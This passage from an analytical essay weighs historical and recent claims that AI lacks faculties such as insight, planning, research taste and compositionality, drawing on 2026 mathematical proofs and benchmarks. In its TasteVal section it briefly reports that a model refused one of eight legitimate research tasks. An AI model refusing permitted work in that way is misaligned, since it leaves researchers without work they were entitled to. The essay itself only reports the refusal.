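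Results from the 2026 competition show that a much weaker model can score well with enough preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed open-source model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents test a guess about the rules with a few actions, then record in files which guesses they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. One version also used a model trained by reinforcement learning on records of such agents at work. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. However, ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, attributed its earlier gains to better underlying models and the use of images, and found that handmade tools hurt performance.

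Several features of the test limit how much practice can help. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. The designers also compared games in pairs, and treated two as too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Companies whose models take the test must agree not to keep any data from it. Astra is therefore unlikely to have earned its score by memorising solutions. Practice could still have taught it habits that help in any game of this format, such as trying each control once, looking for the object that moves and checking what changed when a level ended.

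With such practice, Astra would still have had to find the rules of each new game, and it did so in fewer actions than most people. The human testers had habits of their own too, and many had presumably played video games before. Success gained this way would show that models can learn how to learn within a family of tasks, which the strong version of Chollet's claim denies. It would not rule out a narrower version, that models learn efficiently only in families where they have had a great deal of training. The foundation has already come close to saying this in its remarks about reasoning models.

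OpenAI has some evidence that the ability extends beyond grids. Its researchers cite a demonstration in which the earlier Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model may have known a lot about the original. A better test would use new games in formats that no benchmark has used, such as games played through sound or text, or games whose rules change during play. Researchers would give people and models the same games and count their actions, as ARC Prize did. If Astra's advantage disappeared in every unfamiliar format, practice would be the likely explanation for its success on the grids. If Astra stayed near human efficiency, the narrower claim would be doubtful too. ARC Prize is taking a different direction with ARC-AGI-4, which is supposed to measure whether a system can come up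 with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Faisal says ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027.

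## Mathematical insight and research judgement

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 know how to win every game in it, but nobody knows the answer to a research question beforehand, or even whether it has one. Critics have argued that finding such answers takes a faculty that machines lack, which they have called insight, judgement or taste.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued for the strongest form of the claim, that no computer of any design can have mathematical insight, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His argument relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check any proof. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that F cannot prove. In effect,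 G means "F cannot prove this sentence", so it is true.

In simplified form, Penrose's argument runs like this:

1. Suppose a program could reproduce all the reasoning by which mathematicians come to know truths of arithmetic. Then some formal system F proves exactly the truths they can know.
2. Mathematicians know that their reasoning is sound, so they know that F is consistent.
3. If F is consistent, then G is true and F cannot prove it.
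4. So mathematicians know that G is true.
5. But F proves everything they can know, including G, which contradicts step 3. So there is no such program.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, rejects step 2. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove that much. To go further, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and they have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege trusted the logical system he had used as a foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902. A program that captured all our reasoning would also be enormous, and we might not recognise it as ours, so we couldn't conclude that this particular F is consistent just because we trust our own reasoning.

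Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt in principle. But that makes it an argument about an ideal mathematician, and nobody has shown that real mathematicians have the insight it requires. Turing made much the same point in 1950, when he observed that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

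### A missing faculty and some missing discoveries

*Should We Fear Large Language Models?* (Zhang, 2024) makes a much weaker claim. It derives a list of mental faculties from the philosophy of Kant and Heidegger, and regards a language model as the counterpart of only one of them, the "Faculty of Verbal Knowledge". On this account, models can directly apply what they know, but they manage only "Pseudo Rational Reasoning" and no creative reasoning, because nobody has built counterparts of other faculties, such as the "Faculty of Judgement". Creative reasoning includes mapping a problem onto something unrelated and bringing back what one learns there, as well as forming new concepts and theories from evidence.

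Zhang attributes all this to a "current lack" and sees promising first steps towards the first kind of creative reasoning, so later successes wouldn't contradict the paper. The faculties are also hard to test separately, because Zhang allows them to overlap. The claim that models could not reason creatively is easier to test.

Until 2025 many people made a simpler observation, that language models had not made discoveries. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that a person who knew that much medicine, for example, would surely notice that a treatment for one illness should help with another. The lack of discoveries could have meant that models lacked insight, or that they lacked the means to work on one problem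 for days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself makes no sense. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of this function that determine how the primes are distributed lie on a single vertical line.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which refereed one another's work. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis. Claude had combined recent work by several mathematicians with a paper that Enrico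 Bombieri published in 2000. Patel had asked about just this kind of connection between pieces already in the literature.

The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no way for these approaches to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Anthropic didn't expect them to either. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved it with an argument that Alpöge describes as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov.

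Stepanov's argument applies to function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. It limits the number N of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero, repeated m times, at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so Nm ≤ d. The repetition, called multiplicity, therefore lowers the limit on N from d to d/m. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

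Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the real situation that resembled it. Using ideas from the toy setting, they tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof needed. His timeline covers about six weeks and starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on October 6.

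Carrying a method over from function fields to whole numbers is close to the first kind of creative reasoning in Zhang's scheme. But mathematicians already knew the two settings were related, and Alpöge describes the turn to theta lifts as a joint step. He credits Claude in particular with the length of the chain.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because a program could correctly prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, the statement being proved also needs checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the statement came from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, and that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. It also reports that two programs confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that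 several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check, which found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Two of the checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. Gödel showed that set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The people who certified the result were therefore trusting a system without having the kind of knowledge that Penrose's second step requires, and they were still able to do mathematics.

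People will take longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models. In the November 22 version, the central inequality still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove.

### Permanents and determinants

On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both are calculated from all the products of n entries that take one entry from each row and one from each column. There are n! such products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make the determinant easy to calculate, because one can simplify the table row by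 row without changing the answer. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

Valiant conjectured that there is no shortcut, at least with addition and multiplication alone: the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the Anthropic proof shows that at least

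exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations are necessary, for some constant c. A fixed power of n can be written as nᵏ = exp(k log n). The exponent in the new bound is larger than k log n as soon as c (log n)^(1/3) exceeds k, which eventually happens however large k is. The bound is still far below 2ⁿ, but it is enough to prove the conjecture.

People contributed less to the VP ≠ VNP proof than to the Riemann one. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, also with a computer-checked version. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. It also cites the Cambridge researcher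 Tom Gur, who thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques. Lean checked Claude's proof, but two days after the release no mathematician had yet worked through the argument by hand, according to *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (Naru News, 2026).

Models have therefore made discoveries, so we no longer need to explain why they hadn't. Penrose's argument survives in a narrower sense. Both conjectures now have proofs in a formal system, and he never denied that a computer could in principle find such proofs, if only by listing every possible one. But he used non-computable insight to explain what mathematicians do, and a computer has now solved some of the hardest problems they were working on. Mathematicians' ability to do such work is therefore not evidence that they have this insight.

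### Testing the choice of experiments

A proof does not show how well its author chose what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested such choices directly, in AI research, in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measured the last two. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them secret to avoid contamination.

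Each participant, whether a person or a model, acted as the "Researcher" and described experiments in words. The "Coder", always a separate Claude Opus 4.8 agent, wrote and ran the programs and reported the results. Nobody told it whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, an AI processor, within a total of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

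The fixed Coder matters because a researcher with a good idea but buggy code can easily lose to one with a dull idea. When everyone uses the same Coder, the same description should produce much the same program, whoever wrote it. Differences in the final score then come mainly from which experiments people and models chose and what they concluded from the results. The separation isn't perfect, because clearer descriptions may get better code, and Opus 4.8 may find another Claude model easier to understand than a person. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, and it did about as well as when it directed the Coder. So dividing the work didn't noticeably hold that model back, although it might have held back the people.

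The measure of taste is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's hours of computation to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score.

The score used is the worse of the two final scores. If an expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed so much between tasks. The test was demanding for the model, though, because it compared the model's typical run with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data, and comparing everyone on the other seven barely changed the result. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

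The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way. Models also benefited from a clear score to aim at, which real research seldom provides. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never had to work without the score.

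Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known components, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a component. Because experienced researchers also invented nothing new in this test, the result does not support Zhang's view or show that models lack the ability to invent.

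### Guidance, volume and luck

Some of the insight behind the Riemann proof was arguably Alpöge's, because he picked the setting and nobody knows whether Claude would have found it alone. Human guidance explains much less of the August result, because "keep going" and "believe in yourself" contain no mathematics. But Sumner did supply one important piece of research judgement by deciding to continue after 650 failures, when Claude was sceptical.

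Blind search could not have found these proofs, although those 650 failures may suggest that Claude replaced insight with a great deal of search. If a proof had only 100 steps and ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try. Something has to pick out the promising ones, as Dreyfus said of chess players. The Riemann proof also did not need 17 million lines, since Rubinstein has also checked a version with 76,000, which appeared five days after the first.

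TasteVal prevents a model from winning by running more experiments, but only the clock limits how much it thinks between them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval includes no improvement. Some of what they call taste may therefore be a large amount of easy thinking. Experts also think while they wait, and few people would call their judgement fake for that reason.

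Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures, so outsiders rarely know how many problems a model tried. How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, but nobody can prove the Riemann hypothesis that way, so one such proof would be enough to show that a system could do it. To show that a model is reliable, a company would have to report its failures as well. If the model tried a thousand famous problems and solved three, the three proofs would still be valid, but a mathematician would have little reason to expect it to solve a new problem.

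Selective reporting could also mean that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, more often than any other. A week before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still forecast a solution around 2035.

### What a claim of discovery should disclose

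Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but they can't tell from the proof alone whether the model reasoned its way to it or borrowed from someone without credit. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims of reasoning cannot be refuted, and so are not scientific, unless developers make four things public:

- the code they used to train the model;
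- the training data, in a form that others can search;
- the model itself, including its parameters;
- the full record of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

Mossel also wants researchers to report all their attempts, including failed ones, and to estimate what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without AI.

Anthropic's August report meets part of this standard. It gives the number of failed ideas, describes Sumner's prompts and links to detailed transcripts. It does not provide the training data, which Mossel considers perhaps the most important item. No major commercial developer releases that data. For the Riemann hypothesis, the historical record is a rough substitute for the last comparison, since mathematicians without such models had failed to prove it for 167 years.

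The demand for training data is reasonable when a model proves a minor lemma that may already appear in an obscure paper. It matters less for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a complete earlier proof, though parts of the argument could still come from other people's work. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Moshkovitz found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A proof can therefore contain what an expert considers a new idea and still give poor credit to earlier work. OpenAI's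 September announcement about Navier–Stokes, another famous problem, also led to a dispute over credit (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

### Which problems are worth solving?

People chose nearly all the problems in this section. Riemann and Valiant posed theirs long before language models existed. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks in TasteVal, and acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to pick problems, though their definition of taste includes it. The best sign of this ability in these results is a small one from August, when Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but recognised that a by-product of the attempt was worth having and volunteered to write it up.

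Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer to a test in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. The benchmark measures agreement with people, not accuracy about which project would have produced more. Because an earlier Claude model wrote the proposals, it also tests how well models judge ideas but not how well they find them.

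In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics respond to each success by demanding whatever AI hasn't done yet. Sceptics who now demand that AI choose good research problems could be doing this, but scientists have always considered choosing problems a large part of good judgement. To test this ability properly, researchers and models would each need to list problems, and other people would need to work on both lists with equal resources. Experts could then judge the results some years later, without knowing who proposed each problem.

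## How these claims fared as models improved

The seven missing-faculty claims have these records:

| Claim and date | Strength | Test named in advance? | First result | December 2026 | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers lack chess intuition (1965) | Any digital computer | Partly: playing well | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967 | False for choosing strong moves without search | Search, then learning from examples |
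| Language models lack System 1 (2025) | Current models | No | Models had already made people's tempting errors in 2023 | False for quick answers; open for switching between fast and slow | Separating the meanings of "System 1" |
| Vision-language models lack Gestalt perception (2025) | This method | Yes | Models found almost no hidden pictures | False for silhouettes; stands for figures hidden in scenes, without tools | Better tests; retrained encoders on some pictures |
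| Language models can't plan (2022) | This method | Yes | Some models solved no disguised problems | False | Training for reasoning |
| Language models lack theory of mind (2022) | Current models | Yes | Models failed | False for standard false-belief stories; reliability in doubt | Newer models, then training for reasoning |
| Language models can't learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently (2019) | This method | Yes | GPT-3 scored 0% | False for new games in one format; open elsewhere | Training for reasoning, then a harness that preserves it |
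| Machines lack mathematical insight (1989) or research judgement (2024) | Any computer; current models | No | No discoveries by 2023 | False for proving major conjectures; open for choosing problems | Longer reasoning by many agents; details undisclosed |

No claim in the table has held up in its broad form, but each has a narrower version that still holds or that nobody has tested properly. Three more cases add a little to the sample.

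### Common sense and the Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of sentences. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and changing that one word changes whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas, after the researcher who wrote the first one.

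*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs improved on the challenge. It ran as a competition only once, in 2016, when the best of six programs scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

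Some of the test's creators helped write the paper, and they concluded that passing the test had not shown common sense. Simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Another group found that accuracy fell significantly when they corrected for lax scoring, clues in the wording and leaks into the training data. The creators also cited nonsensical answers that models were still giving in 2022. That evidence is now old, but their criticism of the test doesn't depend on it.

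### A bet about five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in June 2022 about compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this required an internal model of the world and was about as hard as building a complete AI.

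They bet $100 on five descriptions, one of them a stained-glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth. On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would get ten tries at each. Alexander would win if the model got at least three of the five descriptions exactly right.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the scores. DALL-E 2 got none of the five right. Alexander claimed victory after three months with pictures from Google's Imagen, but evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only one of the five. In January 2024 they accepted two from DALL-E 3. On the agreed date, ChatGPT 4o got all five right, each on the first attempt.

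Surge AI had summarised Alexander as arguing that bigger, but not fundamentally different, models would fix such errors. The bet couldn't test this because its terms allowed any kind of image model. Vitor lost the bet on how soon machines could draw the pictures, but the result doesn't show whether they needed a model of the world to do it.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. ChatGPT 4o also failed four times in a row to draw a stage whose cast included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. But it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a basketball balanced on it, so its ability was not limited to the five descriptions.

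Newer models no longer show some of the failures Marcus publicised. Marcus reported in *Image generation* that in June 2025 Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle (Willison, 2026). Marcus predicts that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

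### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the normal way. A language whose grammar depended on counting words would probably be impossible. In March 2023 Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", because in their view the programs lack the inborn constraints that guide children. Unlike most claims that models lack a faculty, this one predicts that models will succeed where people would fail.

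The article linked to one experiment, on an older type of network. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger one. The researchers trained copies of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on English text altered in several ways. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions and reversed them in others. In another version, they put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts new text.

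Every altered language was harder for the model than its English control. Random shuffles were much harder, but reversed sentences were only somewhat harder, and the counting rule made very little difference to perplexity. In a more specific test, however, the model predicted the marker less confidently when it had to count.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the control language put the marker next to the verb, so the model may have found it easier only because the marker was closer. A matched control would also move the marker away from the verb, but to a place that grammar determines, such as the end of the verb's object. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, add that the hardest languages were random or unusually complex, so any learner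 would struggle with them. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini et al.'s ranking of the languages arbitrary, because no linguistic principle explains why one is more impossible than another.

Attempts to extend the experiment have produced conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested 12 languages and found each easier to learn than its altered versions, apart from one insignificant exception in Italian. However, English with its words shuffled in groups of three was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used nine languages and a partly different set of alterations. The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They tokenized the text differently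 and changed some training settings, which they acknowledge might explain the discrepancy. But they reasonably add that a good measure of learnability shouldn't depend so much on such choices.

Two of Kallini's co-authors, Futrell and Mahowald, replied to the critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language. Hunter notes that people may learn an artificial rule with mental faculties other than the one children use for language, which weakens this evidence.

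Taken literally, the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease is false, since random shuffles were much harder for GPT-2 to learn than English. Whether language models share the human bias against counting rules is still an open question. The experiments by Kallini, Yang and Ziv all used GPT-2, so they reveal little about the models of 2026.

### Did scale solve it?

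People often attribute the critics' defeats to models getting bigger. The Winograd schemas fit this explanation best, because language models trained on huge amounts of text beat every earlier approach, although developers often trained the models further on similar sentences. Scale also helped somewhat with theory of mind.

Scale explains much less of the progress on planning and unfamiliar puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed very low until OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 did far better on long tasks than V3, which has the same underlying network but lacks R1's training for reasoning.

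Harnesses and tools matter most when a model has the ability but keeps losing its work, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. In other cases, a better test changed the conclusion about the same model. Removing unsolvable river crossings strengthened the evidence that models had the tested ability, while adding true-belief stories to theory-of-mind tasks weakened it. For the five pictures and the mathematical proofs, the companies have published too little to separate the causes.

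When scores rise with model size, the ability being tested may not have grown as much. nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that larger models also get better at inferring the task from a prompt. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most language tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on each task. Scale may therefore have reduced an auxiliary problem, difficulty in identifying the task, as well as adding ability.

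The same post forecast that larger language models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. The proofs of 2026 show that this forecast was wrong about language models, but it may still be right about scaling alone, because developers also changed the training. The author no longer fully supported some of the post's claims when publishing it.

### Which claims lasted?

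Claims tied to a public score in a fixed format have recently failed fastest. Models took nine years to pass 90% on the Winograd schemas, about five to do well on ARC-AGI-1, and about seven months to come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can train for a public score, so a high one may be better evidence that models have learned the format than that they have the faculty.

Some claims have held up so far, partly because they are narrow. Models without image tools still seem very poor at finding large figures hidden in detailed scenes. The claim that larger models trained in the old way would not learn to plan has also held up well.

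Other claims have lasted because nobody can test them, and a claim's age is evidence for it only if people have had the means and a reason to refute it. Penrose's argument has survived since 1989 partly because it concerns what an ideal mathematician could know. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if training continued until "the heat death of the universe". Leading models now also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers, so their successes can't refute a claim about training on language alone.

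### Moving the goalposts

The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop regarding the solution as a sign of intelligence. Alexander makes a similar complaint and says that better pattern-matching has so far achieved everything that supposedly required "real understanding". If critics replace every test that models pass with a new one, no evidence can count against their claims.

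The critics reply that a test can turn out to be bad because a machine may pass it for the wrong reason. The Yale Review describes, for example, a neural network that learned to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. The history of the Winograd schemas supports this reply, since people who wanted the test to work ended up rejecting it.

The date of an objection helps show whether it is a fair correction or an excuse. In February 2011, eight years before machines did well on the schemas, Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the schemas' creators that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this narrow kind of sentence. Marcus told Alexander in June 2022 that success on particular prompts would not settle the general question, so he did not invent that objection after the bet. In early 2024, Surge AI asked how well the bet measured understanding, while still expecting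 Alexander to win.

An objection raised only after a machine has passed a test deserves more suspicion, especially if it would have applied equally well before. It may still be correct, but the critic should say what result on the new test would change their mind. Marcus's forecast for 2027 at least has a date, but "easy to find" is vague, and anyone can lengthen a description until the model fails. Alexander suspects that people would also fail to draw a long description after hearing it once.

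Optimists can also shift the standard for success. Alexander introduces the bet as one about whether AI would "master" compositionality, but its terms required only three correct pictures out of five.

### Claims that people forget

These ten cases are not a random sample, because they are claims that attracted attention and tests. A claim later refuted by a famous machine's performance also makes a better story than one that still holds. Suppose critics made 100 claims, and half have been refuted. If people remember 80% of the refuted claims and 20% of the rest, they will remember 40 refuted claims and ten that still hold, so the failure rate will look like 80% instead of 50%.

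These four cases are not independent, and together they are closer to one surprise for the critics than to four. Training for reasoning, which became important in late 2024, changed the results on planning, grid puzzles and theory of mind, and probably contributed to the results in mathematics.

A single machine can refute the claim that no machine will ever do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. The number of refuted "never" claims can therefore only rise, even if many of the remaining ones are true.

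### When optimists were wrong

Optimists have a poor record too, especially on dates. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years was 30 years too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, radiologists' jobs showed no sign of disappearing. Hinton erred partly by treating reading scans as a radiologist's whole job.

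Alexander expected problems like those in the five pictures to disappear within "a few months", but that took three years. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They gave a 90% chance that Surge AI's evaluators would declare the bet won in 2023, which did not happen. Metaculus forecasters were far too pessimistic about the Riemann hypothesis, though, so they don't always err on the side of optimism.

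Philosophers of science have criticised optimists for a different reason. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims about scaling. The weak one is that a model's prediction error on new data falls with training computation C according to a power law:

error = a × Cᵏ,

where a is a constant and k is typically between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times as much computation would then reduce the error to between 85% and 45% of its previous value. Researchers can check this, but a lower prediction error doesn't by itself tell anyone what a model can do.

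The strong claim is that new abilities will emerge, suddenly and unpredictably, as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute this, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. An apparent jump may also come from the choice of measure, such as counting only the Tower of Hanoi puzzles a model solves perfectly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to name the abilities and register their predictions before testing.

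This demand is fair, since optimists ask the same of critics. Alexander largely met it by naming the pictures, the pass mark and the date. But he did not specify that scaling had to be the cause, so his success is stronger evidence for a forecast about AI in general than for the scaling hypothesis.

### How much to discount a new claim

In seven of the ten cases, critics were broadly right about what the machines of their time could not do. The exceptions are the claims about System 1, impossible languages and, in part, Gestalt perception. There is therefore little reason to distrust a critic who reports that today's models fail a well-designed test. But such a report can go out of date within months, so readers need to know which models the critic tested.

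Predictions that the failure will last deserve much less trust. Suppose someone would otherwise see a 50% chance that systems built on language models will still fail at a certain task in five years. If the task has a clear score that developers can train for, the record might reasonably lower that to about 25%, though this figure is a judgement. Ten independent refutations would justify a much larger change, but these cases are not independent, and some are not refutations.

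Claims about abilities with no clear score deserve a smaller discount, perhaps to 40%, because developers have less to aim at and successes are harder to recognise. Claims that scaling alone will not supply an ability deserve hardly any discount. The results on planning and ARC-AGI-1 both support such claims, even though systems with additional training later succeeded at both.

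## What evidence would confirm or refute such a claim

A failed test supports a missing-faculty claim only to the extent that a model with the faculty would have been likelier to pass. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

P(failure | faculty absent) / P(failure | faculty present).

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a failed test supports the claim that a model lacks a faculty. The numerator is the probability that a model without the faculty would fail the test. The denominator is the probability that a model with the faculty would fail anyway, perhaps because the test also depends on something else. We multiply the prior odds that the faculty is absent by this ratio to get the updated odds. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence either way.

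### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack some faculty, so the odds are 1 to 1. A model without it would fail a certain test 95% of the time and pass now and then by luck. But the test also demands an awkward answer format, so a model with the faculty would fail 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure raises the probability of absence from 50% to

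0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

The researchers then fix the format, and a model with the faculty would now fail only 10% of the time. The ratio becomes 9.5, and a failure raises the probability that the faculty is absent to 90%. Failing this easier test is therefore much better evidence for the critic's claim.

Three independent failures on the flawed test would multiply the odds that the faculty is absent by about 4, raising the probability to 80%. But if the test's format caused one failure, it probably caused the others too, and repeating the test adds almost no evidence. A benchmark with a thousand questions in one format has the same problem.

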